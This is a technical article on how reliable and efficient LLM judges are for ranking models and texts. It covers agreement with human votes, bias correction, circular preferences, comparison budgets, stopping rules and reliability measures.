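Han and Kim tested this with five recent judges. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering nine models and 33 of the 36 possible model pairs, and had each judge compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. If a judge's two verdicts conflicted, they counted the comparison as a tie.

They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis code before collecting these verdicts. They expected the median Kendall correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking to be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

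For the 23 pairs in which voters preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%, the table also shows how many needed 25, 50 or 100 verdicts before 95% of random samples favoured the voters' choice.

| Source of verdicts | Kendall with human ranking | 25 | 50 | 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | – | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
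| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Majority of the five judges | 0.78 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.89 means 2 of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, while 0.17 means 15 are. Where Haiku and Flash-Lite agree with voters, their verdicts are less noisy than individual human votes, since 25 verdicts were enough for 22 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. For the other three judges, 100 verdicts didn't recover the voters' choice on 26% to 70% of the pairs.

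The last column mixes two problems, because the judge may prefer the wrong model or may be nearly undecided. Han and Kim also looked at the 23 pairs with a statistically significant human winner. Luna had a significant winner in 14 of them and was wrong in seven. Opus had a significant winner in 17 and was wrong in two. Many of Opus's failures are therefore probably near-ties, which a larger sample could settle either way. If a judge prefers the right model on 52% of prompts, it takes about 1,700 prompts for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

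Some of the disagreement is systematic. Voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did. More prompts of the same kind won't average out preferences like these. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt it, but Haiku also ran without reasoning.

None of this shows that the voters were right. Larger models might give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, which would lower their agreement with voters without making their verdicts worse.

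In the anchor study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the loss from skipping comparisons was small next to the judge's disagreement with people. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings from single anchors had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the judge's full ranking but only 0.48 with the human ranking. The full ranking's correlation with the human ranking was only slightly higher, at 0.495. The ranking from an average anchor therefore puts about 60 of the 231 pairs in a different order than people do, compared with about 58 for the full ranking, so the extra 157,500 comparisons correct a net of about two pairs.

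For the five judges in that study, the correlation between the full ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. Some of the gap between the rankings may come from different prompts rather than bias. The human ranking came from the general Chatbot Arena leaderboard, while the judges saw 750 selected prompts, and a model can do better on one set than on the other. Han and Kim avoid this problem because their judges and voters saw the same answers.

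A stronger judge reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with known winners. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 32% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B and in 12% to 15% for MiniMax's much stronger models. With the stronger models, a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

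Asking the same judge for several votes does little to correct the errors those votes share. On LLMBar, predictions of the majority vote's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for correlated errors.

Correcting a suspected bias can also make the results worse. On SummEval, longer summaries tend to have higher human scores. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, removing the judge's preference for length lowered top-k recall from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Without human scores, a researcher can't tell whether such a preference is a bias or a sign of good judgement.

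### How many human labels a judge can save

A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average score for a model. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels n answers as right or wrong, and people label a separate sample of m answers that the judge has also labelled. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong,

corrected score = judge's average on the n answers − average of (judge label − human label) on the m answers

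*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. If p is the share of answers that the judge labels as right, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of judge label − human label)/m

Extra judge labels shrink only the first term, and the second shrinks only with more human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about a related correction. Judge labels are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set, although combining the two can still give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

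Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge labels 90% of the answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge mislabels 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones, so half of its 200 rejections are false.

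Each human label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The judge's label minus the human label is −1 for 10% of answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is also 0.09. The basic correction therefore doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited judge labels.

A better version gives the judge's labels half weight wherever they appear. This lowers the variance to 0.05, so the researcher needs 56% as many human labels for the same precision. When the judge and the model are both 99% accurate, the best case is 50.5%. The percentage approaches 50% as accuracy rises but never reaches it.

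Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows. A judge much more accurate than the model can save more, but the strongest models may have no clearly better judge, so the limit matters most for them.

Cutting a judge's budget from 240 comparisons to 28 makes the judge cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed to correct the judge's bias.

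### Preferences with no correct order

Even if human opinion doesn't matter, the full comparison may have no correct order to recover. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every possible ranking contradicts at least one verdict. Three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) contradict only one, so picking the ranking with the fewest contradictions leaves a three-way tie. Counting wins also leaves a tie, because each candidate has one.

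Judging fewer pairs can hide inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it never compares C with A, the other two verdicts fit the order A, B, C. If it skips the comparison of A with B instead, they fit B, C, A. Either ranking looks consistent, but it depends on which pair was skipped.

Circles of this kind were rare when GPT-4-Turbo compared models on AlpacaEval, but they are more common in other tasks. Qian and colleagues report that, on average, 44% of triples were circular when eight small judges compared how engaging the TopicalChat replies were. With six replies and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples (40%) can be circular, so their count must include pairs in which the judge picked a different winner when the two replies were swapped.

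Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use circular triples, or triads, to tell unreliable judgements from too few comparisons. In a triad without a circle, exactly one candidate beats both of the others. If candidate i has w_i wins, the number of circular triads in a full comparison is therefore

T = N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency, a measure from 1940, compares this with the largest possible number:

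ζ = 1 − T/T_max

For an even number of candidates N, the maximum number of circular triads, T_max, is N(N² − 4)/24. Sixteen summaries form 560 triads, of which at most 168 can be circular. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces 140 circular triads on average, so its ζ is about 0.17. A judge that produces no circular triads has a ζ of 1.

One can estimate ζ from a partial set of comparisons by using the triads in which the judge has compared all three pairs. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 30 candidates whose full comparison had a ζ of 0.86. The estimate was right on average whether the partial set included 20% of the pairs or all of them. Over that range, the Kendall correlation between rankings from two random subsets rose from about 0.55 to 1.

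If ζ is high but the rankings disagree, the evaluation needs more comparisons. If ζ is low, more comparisons won't make the judge's preferences consistent.

The estimate needs many complete triads. If the judge compares 24 of the 120 pairs of summaries for an article, only about four of the 560 triads are complete. This could be enough to assess a judge over 100 articles, but not to check the ranking for a single article.

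Pokharel and colleagues also had three small open models rank homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings on all four, although it had the lowest ζ on three. The models saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random, so position bias may have caused some of the circles.

They also found that the share of circular triads stayed the same as the number of candidates grew. They concluded that the judges' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which candidates far apart in the ranking rarely form circular triads. However, their smaller sets were random subsets of the same candidates. A random triad from a random subset is also a random triad from the whole set, so the share would stay the same on average for any judge. Their simulation instead adds candidates at a fixed distance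 from each other, so the typical gap grows as candidates are added.

As Pokharel and colleagues point out, these measures can't detect a judge with a consistent bias.

Ties can also lead to contradictions. If the judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, no set of scores fits all three verdicts. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) counted both kinds of contradiction in rankings of 20 models. It used 80 questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. For each of the 400 versions, two judges each compared all 190 pairs of models, for a total of 76,000 comparisons per judge.

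Versions with more contradictory loops of three or four models tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. For each of eight question categories, the researchers then kept the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest loops and ranked the models using random sets of 20 of these. This filter raised the average Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.864 to 0.888 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.834 to 0.860 with M-Prometheus-14B, an open judge.

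Almost all of GPT-5's net gain came from information extraction and writing questions, and both judges did worse on humanities questions. When the researchers kept at most two versions of each question, GPT-5's correlation was 0.860, no better than without the filter. The filter may therefore work partly by selecting questions on which the models clearly differ, rather than by removing bad judgements.

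### When fewer comparisons give a better ranking

The filtered MT-Bench rankings were better than the rankings from all the data. Fathullah and Gales also found that performance peaked with only part of the data in many of their SummEval tests.

They suggest overconfidence as a partial explanation. A judge is overconfident if its verdicts are right less often than its probabilities imply. As they narrowed the set to comparisons in which FlanT5-3B was more confident, accuracy on coherence rose at first but fell among the most confident ones.

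The reordering rule tends to leave pairs that look far apart until the end. If the judge's most confident verdicts include many mistakes, adding them last would lower the correlation, so the correlation could peak before every pair has been compared.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which moves every probability towards 0.5 by an amount that depends on a number T:

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

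Fathullah and Gales chose the T that minimised FlanT5-3B's calibration error for each criterion. These are the errors in percentage points:

| Probabilities | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 9.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Both orders averaged | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| One order, scaled | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Both orders averaged, scaled | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

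Scaling nearly removes the calibration error, but Fathullah and Gales argue that it can't change the ranking. The formula for p′ implies

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/T) × ln(p/(1 − p))

In the Bradley-Terry model, ln(p/(1 − p)) is the score difference s_i − s_j, so the scaled probabilities fit the scores s_i/T. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

Qian and colleagues add the condition that the original probabilities must fit one set of scores exactly. Real judges give inconsistent probabilities, so scaling can change the order. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.60 against B and 0.80 against C, and gives B a probability of 0.99 against C. A's average is 0.700 and B's is 0.695, so A comes first. Scaling with T = 2 changes the three probabilities to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.91. A's average is now 0.61 and B's is 0.68, so B comes first.

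Keeping only the verdicts has the same effect as setting T close to zero. If scaling never changed the ranking, verdicts and probabilities would therefore correlate equally with human scores. In Qian and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on coherence, the correlation was 0.514 for verdicts and 0.448 for probabilities, so softening overconfident probabilities might affect the peak.

Some of the peak may also be due to chance. The highest point on a noisy curve is usually above the final value, even if the true curve never falls. For example, six of the 22 anchors agreed better with people than the full comparison did, and the best, Qwen3 32B, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.495 for the full comparison. But the average anchor did slightly worse than the full comparison, and identifying the best one required a human ranking.

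### Weighting several judges by reliability

Fathullah and Gales suggest averaging several judges or prompts to reduce overconfidence. Simple averaging gives a bad judge as much influence as a good one, so Qian and colleagues estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons, much as the judge-aware method for ranking models does. Each judge's σ corresponds to 1/γ in that method, so a judge with a small σ has more influence on the scores.

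They tested it on all the SummEval comparisons with eight open judges. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores:

| Judges | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 0.612 | 0.449 | 0.402 | 0.553 | 0.504 |
| All eight, equal weight | 0.539 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| All eight, weighted | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.430 | 0.542 | 0.505 |

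Weighting raises the jury's average by 0.011, which only brings it level with the best single judge, and the jury takes eight times as many calls. The jury's advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to pick the best judge, which would require human scores. Weighting also did about as well as a version that averaged 0.502 by using human scores to choose a separate temperature for each judge and criterion.

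On TopicalChat, weighting raised the average over four criteria from 0.585 to 0.598. A version that used only verdicts reached 0.602.

The weights mostly reflect how consistent a judge is. Across the eight SummEval judges, 1/σ correlated more strongly with the share of non-circular triads (0.90) than with agreement with human scores (0.72). Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most judges may therefore remain.

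Judges from different companies may share errors too. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the prompts where none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. But each prompt had only one vote, so an unusual voter would make all three judges look wrong at once.

Requiring two judges to agree mainly helped when one of them was bad. Of Luna's 14 significant conclusions, seven were right. When Haiku had to agree, seven of eight conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the last one, so combining them gained nothing.

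### When the judge's full ranking is the right reference

These objections matter less if the aim is only to reproduce a chosen judge's ranking with fewer judgements. A leaderboard may define its ranking by a particular judge, or a researcher may already have checked the judge against human judgements. In either case, the judge's biases are part of what the evaluation is supposed to measure, and its full ranking is the right reference.

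The judge's full ranking is also a sensible reference for testing selection rules and anchors. A partial ranking that agrees better with people than the full ranking may have dropped misleading comparisons by chance. This looks like an improvement when measured against human scores but counts as an error against the judge's full ranking, which is correct if the method is supposed to reproduce that ranking.

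Requiring a partial set of judgements to reproduce the full ranking exactly can be too strict. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the order of these three candidates in the full ranking may depend on tiny differences in probability or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Comparing estimated scores or win rates instead would avoid penalising the partial set for ordering them differently.

A judge that writes out its verdicts may not reproduce its own ranking either. Han and Kim had each judge repeat 500 comparisons twice, in both orders each time. All three results were the same for 100% of prompts with Flash-Lite, 87% with Opus and 81% with Luna. Running the full comparison twice would show how closely the judge's two rankings match, and a ranking from a partial set can't reasonably be expected to match the full one more closely than that.

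## Applying a reported saving to a new evaluation

Liusie and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2024 paper that, with many texts, using as few as 2% of the comparisons can perform about as well as using all of them. Someone with a different number of texts can't assume that 2% of their own pairs will be enough.

### Why percentages don't transfer

The 1,056 HANNA stories form 1,114,080 pairs, counting both orders. Two percent of these is 22,282 comparisons, or about 21 per story. Sixteen texts form only 240 ordered pairs, and 2% of those is 4.8 comparisons. Even five comparisons would cover at most ten texts, leaving at least six without a score.

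A fixed share f of the ordered pairs gives f × (N − 1) comparisons per candidate, so a percentage that is ample for a long list can be too small for a short one. Linking all N candidates takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and 2% of the ordered pairs reaches that number only when there are 50 or more candidates.

Applying a reported percentage to a new dataset can also overestimate the number of comparisons needed. FlanT5-3B needed 28.1 of 240 comparisons, or 11.7%, to reach its 90% target for coherence. Judging 11.7% of the HANNA pairs would take about 130,000 calls, many times more than are needed for that dataset.

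The number of comparisons per candidate varies much less in Liusie and colleagues' results for random pairs and the Bradley-Terry model on probabilities. CMCQRD is a set of 658 reading comprehension questions, which the judges ranked by difficulty.

| Dataset | Texts | Calls | Share of all calls | Calls divided by texts | Share of final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 48 | 20% | 3 | 94% to 96% for four of five judges |
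| CMCQRD | 658 | 3,290 | 0.8% | 5 | 95% to 99% |
| HANNA | 1,056 | 5,280 | 0.5% | 5 | 98% to 99% |

For SummEval, the final correlation is the one from the full set of comparisons. For the other two, it is the one at the largest budget shown, 50 comparisons per text. From the first row to the last, the share of calls falls by a factor of about 40, while the calls per text rise from three to five. The paper describes the budget in the last two rows both as 5N comparisons in both orders and as five comparisons for each text. The first description implies twice as many calls, so the true figure may be ten per text, but the share of calls would still vary far more than the calls per text.

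A new evaluation should therefore start from the number of comparisons in which each candidate appears:

comparisons per candidate = 2 × comparisons / N

The average number of comparisons per candidate is twice the total number of comparisons divided by the number of candidates, because each comparison involves two candidates. Some papers leave out the doubling, which halves the number. If every candidate is compared with ten others, the judge compares 67% of the pairs for 16 candidates, 34% for 30, 10% for 100 and 0.9% for 1,056.

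The number of comparisons per candidate, c, transfers better because a candidate's average over c random opponents has an error variance of roughly v/c, where v is the variance of a single result. The number of candidates, N, hardly matters until c gets close to N − 1. But if the new candidates are half as far apart in quality and the judge is equally noisy, ranking them equally well takes about four times as many comparisons.

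Long lists also need slightly more comparisons per candidate if the pairs are completely random, because some candidates will have few opponents by chance. Linking all the candidates then takes about ln N comparisons per candidate, which is 2.8 for 16 candidates and 7 for 1,056. A schedule that gives every candidate the same number of opponents mostly avoids the extra comparisons.

### The "full" comparison on the large datasets

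The 2% claim also has an unusual baseline. For HANNA and CMCQRD, "all comparisons" means the sample of 200,000 comparisons that Liusie and colleagues used. In HANNA, that sample covers 18% of the ordered pairs, or 36% if each of the 200,000 was a pair judged in both orders.

The lower figure is probably right. One passage in the paper gives the number of CMCQRD questions as 550 instead of 658. With 550 questions there are only 150,975 pairs, so 200,000 could be a subset only if the two orders of each pair count separately.

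On HANNA, the test compared a budget of about 2% with one of about 18%. The ranking probably changes little beyond 18%, since each story had already been compared with almost 190 others, but the paper's data can't show this. Fathullah and Gales later used every HANNA comparison as the reference for two small Qwen2.5 judges, so a full comparison of the stories exists, though for different judges and a different human score.

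### From comparisons to calls

Judges cost money per call, and a debiased comparison takes two calls. With the reordering rule, FlanT5-3B reached its 90% target for coherence with 20.4 debiased comparisons or 28.1 comparisons in one order. The debiased version may therefore need 40.8 calls, which is 45% more, even though it uses 27% fewer comparisons.

"May" is necessary because Fathullah and Gales don't state in their tables how they count a debiased pair. Their method section describes one comparison made with two calls, which gives 40.8 calls. If the tables count each order separately, 20.4 is the number of calls, and the judge compared only about ten pairs. That is hard to believe, because ten pairs would leave the 16 summaries in at least six separate groups. The rule may also have sometimes picked a pair again in reverse. The debiased answer would be the same, so the second pick would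 add to the count without needing new calls, and the true number of calls would be below 40.8.

If every debiased comparison takes two calls, debiasing uses more calls in all 15 cases where both figures exist for the reordering rule. The increase ranges from 21% (Qwen2.5-7B on coherence) to 71% (FlanT5-3B on fluency). With the variance rule, debiasing saves calls in three cases, all with Qwen judges. Judging each pair in one order and correcting for position bias is therefore a sensible default for someone who pays per call.

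### Repeats, tokens and waiting time

Repeating a query multiplies the calls again. Suppose a judge's answers on a pair vary between runs with variance w, and the judge also has a fixed error on each pair, with variance u across pairs. A candidate with C calls and R repeats per pair meets C/R opponents. The error variance of its average is then

(u + w/R) / (C/R) = (uR + w) / C

This grows with R, so one query per pair is best while there are new pairs left to judge. Repeats are useful only once the judge has judged every pair, or when someone needs to know how much its answers vary.

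If repeats are necessary, answers don't all need the same number. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide a fixed number of queries among answers that a judge scores several times, giving more queries to answers whose scores vary more. Suppose there are ten answers and 1,000 queries, and one answer's scores have a variance of 1 while the others' have a variance of 0.01. With 100 queries each, the noisy answer's average score has a standard error of 0.10. If queries are proportional to variance, that answer gets about 917 of them, and every answer's average has a standard error of about 0.033. The method has to estimate the variances as it goes, but they prove that its worst error is still close to what it would be if the variances were known. They tested it on single scores, so the benefit for pairwise verdicts is unknown.

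The price of a call depends on its tokens. Suppose an article has 600 tokens, each summary has 80 and the instructions have 40. Comparing two summaries takes 800 input tokens and scoring one takes 720, so the comparison costs only 11% more. With 500-token stories and no article, a comparison takes 1,040 input tokens and a single score takes 540, so the comparison costs almost twice as much. Written reasoning can cost more than the input. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, 300 tokens of reasoning make the summary comparison almost three times as expensive as it would be with a one-letter answer. Long inputs can also rule out a judge. Liusie and colleagues dropped the FlanT5 models on HANNA and CMCQRD because these models accept at most 512 tokens.

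Choosing pairs one at a time is also slower, because each call has to wait for the previous answer. This hardly matters for 16 summaries, since 28 calls at one second each take about half a minute and different articles can run in parallel. But at that rate, the 11,140 HANNA comparisons that Fathullah and Gales used would take over three hours in sequence, plus the time to refit 1,056 scores after every answer, which is why they chose the pairs in batches.

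### Replayed budgets look better than live ones

Researchers who replay stored answers know the full result, so they can see where the efficiency curve crosses the target. Someone running a new evaluation sees only the comparisons made so far and doesn't know where the target is.

A replay also makes it easy to try many rules and keep the one with the lowest measured budget, but that budget will be too low. Suppose five rules are equally good, and each measured budget has a random error with a standard deviation of 3.4 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five measured budgets will on average be about 3.9 comparisons below the true budget, so a true budget of 28 would be measured as about 24. In practice the rules are tested on the same articles and judgements, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller.

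For example, Fathullah and Gales found a slight advantage for the square root of the score gap over its square. This result comes from one judge on one criterion and may be noise, so a researcher would need to check it on new data before choosing the square root because of it.

One remedy is to use some of the inputs to choose the rule, the scoring method and the target, and the others to measure the budget. Another is to fix everything before collecting the judgements, as Han and Kim did by preregistering their analysis code.

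Thresholds for single verdicts have the same problem. A researcher might trust only verdicts with a probability above 0.8 because those were usually right in old data. *SCOPE* (2026) instead sets a threshold that guarantees an error rate of at most a chosen level α among the verdicts it accepts, using a measure of uncertainty that accounts for both orders of the pair. The guarantee holds only if the new pairs are exchangeable with the pairs used to set the threshold, which roughly means that both come from the same source in the same way. An adaptive rule that selects close pairs would break this condition, because close pairs are harder to judge than the random ones used for calibration. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover the ranking that the verdicts produce.

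### Deciding when to stop

Checking whether a ranking has reached 90% of the full comparison's quality requires running the full comparison. The simplest solution is to fix the number of judgements in advance. Alternatives need some estimate of how much the ranking would still change with more judgements.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) compares several stopping rules for finding the best of n alternatives. One stops when the current leader has been compared directly with every other alternative. Another stops when an upper bound on the probability of error falls below a chosen level. The recommended version accepts a leader that is only slightly worse than the best, and it also stops after 2n additional comparisons (60 for 30 candidates). The program reports which condition ended the process, because reaching the comparison limit doesn't mean it reached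 the required certainty. These rules are for picking a winner, so the rest of the ranking may still be poor when they stop.

For the whole ranking, Fathullah and Gales propose the entropy of the estimated scores. With the covariance matrix Σ from the Laplace approximation, it is

H = N(1 + ln 2π)/2 + ln(det Σ)/2

Lower entropy means the scores are less uncertain. At the current scores, adding a comparison with weight w between two candidates whose score difference has variance V lowers the entropy by ½ ln(1 + wV). If wV is 1, the entropy falls by about 0.35, whichever candidate the judge prefers. Entropy therefore mostly measures how many useful comparisons the judge has made.

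In the SummEval test, using entropy to pick the better-ranked article from a pair was right 55% of the time with the Gaussian version and about 65% with the others. This share is called the AUROC, and guessing gives 50%. It ranged from 52% to 70% on single criteria. The better judge, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 62%, lower than Qwen2.5-7B at 66%.

The low value for the Gaussian version isn't surprising, because if all comparisons have the same variance, Σ depends only on which pairs the judge has compared, and in the full set those are the same for every article. The Bradley-Terry version has a different weakness, which is that it gives less weight to comparisons between distant scores. A judge that separates the summaries clearly therefore gets a higher entropy than one that gives them all similar scores.

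This test also used the full set of comparisons for every article, so it doesn't show that entropy indicates when a partial ranking is good enough. An AUROC of 0.65 is too low to support a decision about a single list.

### Separation relative to uncertainty

Jayasinghe and colleagues compare the uncertainty with the spread of the scores. Their Posterior Separation Reliability is

PSR = 1 − (average posterior variance of a score) / (variance of the posterior means)

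The PSR is 1 when no uncertainty is left, 0 when the uncertainty is as large as the spread, and negative when it is larger. In simulations with ten items and 100 comparisons, the PSR started far below zero and rose steadily while the ranking improved.

The number of comparisons rose steadily too, so this result doesn't show that the PSR can be used to tell a good ranking from a bad one at the same budget. The paper gives no PSR value at which to stop, and all its data are simulated.

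It also matters that the PSR is stricter than the usual reliability measures. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, the variance of the true scores is about the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. Let R be the share of this total that comes from the posterior means, which is what reliability normally means. Then

PSR = 2 − 1/R

A reliability of 0.8 corresponds to a PSR of 0.75, and a reliability of 0.5 to a PSR of 0. Applying the conventional threshold of 0.8 to the PSR would therefore require a reliability of 0.83.

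Jayasinghe and colleagues argue that because the PSR uses only the posterior, it doesn't depend on how the program selects pairs. This holds if their model is right, but the model treats repeated comparisons as independent evidence. If an LLM judge repeats its mistakes, the posterior variance, and thus the PSR, would look better than it should.

### Agreement between two halves

A more direct check is to split the comparisons into two random halves, rank the candidates with each, and correlate the two sets of scores. Repeating the split a hundred times and averaging removes the luck of a single split. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation ρ between them understates the reliability of the complete set. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

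R = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

The result can be used to estimate how closely the partial scores match the unseen full comparison. If a partial score is the full score plus a random error from the missing pairs, two independent partial sets of the same size correlate at R, and each correlates with the full scores at √R. A correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking therefore requires R = 0.81, which means the two halves of the partial set have to correlate at 0.81/(2 − 0.81) = 0.68. A correlation of 0.95 requires halves that correlate at 0.82. When pairs are chosen at random, partial scores that correlate at 0.9 with the full ranking usually also keep about 90% of its agreement with human scores, so the 0.9 correlation is a usable substitute for the 90% target.

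Both orders of a pair should go into the same half. Otherwise any mistake the judge makes on that pair can appear in both halves and make them agree too well. Splitting a small set of comparisons can also leave too few in each half to link all the summaries. For example, 28 comparisons of 16 summaries leave 14 in each half, but linking all 16 takes at least 15.

The formula assumes that the judge has seen only a small part of the full set. If it has seen a large part, the check becomes too strict. The two halves never contain the same pair, so a candidate that happens to face easy opponents in one half tends to face hard ones in the other, which pushes the errors of the two halves in opposite directions.

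### Evidence from educational comparative judgement

Exam researchers have worked on the same problem for years. In comparative judgement, teachers or other assessors compare pairs of student essays, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their judgements into scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected 101 comparative judgement datasets, mostly from education, and recalculated two reliability measures for each.

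The first, scale separation reliability (SSR), comes from the fitted model:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The other measure is split-halves reliability, which works like the check above, except that the researchers split the assessors instead of the comparisons. The median was 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for split halves. Correcting 0.79 with the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.88, so most of the difference comes from each half having less data.

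Kinnear and colleagues also list earlier recommendations for how many comparisons each script should appear in. Two are simple minimums of 10 and 20. A third, based on 49 assessments, is 10 to 14 for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. The strictest is 41, which is meant to make the SSR accurate. They themselves advise that ten comparisons for every script are generally enough. The abstract doesn't make clear whether this means that each script appears in ten comparisons or that the total is ten times the number of scripts, which would put each script in 20. Jayasinghe and colleagues use the second count in their simulations, with ten as the usual convention. The second count is also the safer reading for a plan.

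A 0.9 correlation with the full ranking corresponds to a reliability of 0.81, which lies between the two levels in the third recommendation. If R/(1 − R), where R is reliability, grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, scaling from those levels gives between 12 and 26 comparisons per script. The HANNA results suggest that LLM judges that return probabilities need fewer. The medical exam questions, where the judges gave only verdicts, needed 10 to 15 comparisons each to reach about 95% of the final correlation.

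The number of comparisons alone is a poor guide to reliability, though. Across the 64 datasets without adaptive pairing, it explained only 28% of the variation in SSR, and in the fitted model, doubling it raised SSR by only 0.02. Three food-tasting datasets had an SSR below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different foods. A similar problem arises with an LLM judge if the criterion is vague or the candidates are nearly equal.

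The same reliability figure is also weaker evidence that a ranking is right when it comes from one LLM judge than when it comes from two groups of teachers. When the two groups agree, the teachers' personal preferences have partly averaged out, but two halves of one LLM judge's comparisons share all of that judge's preferences.

### Adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Some comparative judgement systems choose pairs adaptively, comparing scripts of similar quality more often. Their supporters reported very high reliability from few comparisons. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the SSR, which could exceed 0.8 even when the verdicts were random. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* also attributes this inflation, under certain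 conditions, to the adaptive part of the algorithm.

A likely mechanism is that the way scripts are paired amplifies early luck. A script that wins its first comparisons by chance is then matched against other winners, so each further win counts as a win over a strong opponent and the model moves the script further up. Scripts that lose early move down in the same way, and there are few comparisons between high and low scripts to correct the distance. If the average squared standard error stays at 0.5 and the variance of the scores grows from 1.5 to 3, the SSR rises from 0.67 to 0.83 without any new information about quality.

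Real datasets fit this pattern. Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without, among datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per script. The adaptive studies could also have been better in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly.

The reordering rule for LLM judges is adaptive in the same sense, so a program shouldn't stop because its SSR has passed 0.8. It is safer to leave some random pairs out of the fit and check how well the fitted scores predict the judge's answers on them. Random or planned pairs don't need this precaution, which is a reason to prefer them, since the adaptive rules may save little.

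### Confidence sets for ranks

A ranking can be certain at the top and uncertain in the middle, which intervals for individual candidates show but a single reliability number can hide. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) resamples the stored judgements with replacement thousands of times, recalculates each model's win rate each time, and takes a 95% interval from the results. It uses the average width of these intervals to measure the judge's consistency.

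To get rank intervals, the researcher also ranks the candidates after fitting the scores to each resample, and records each candidate's position. The middle 95% of a candidate's positions is its rank interval. When ranking models, the researcher should resample whole prompts, because all comparisons on a prompt share the same answers.

If each of 30 candidates has a separate 95% interval for its rank, on average one or two of the intervals will miss the true rank. To cover all ranks at once, the researcher can test all 435 pairs of candidates and count only differences larger than 3.9 standard errors, which is a cautious threshold. If eight candidates are clearly better than Q by this standard and 12 are clearly worse, Q's rank lies between 9 and 18.

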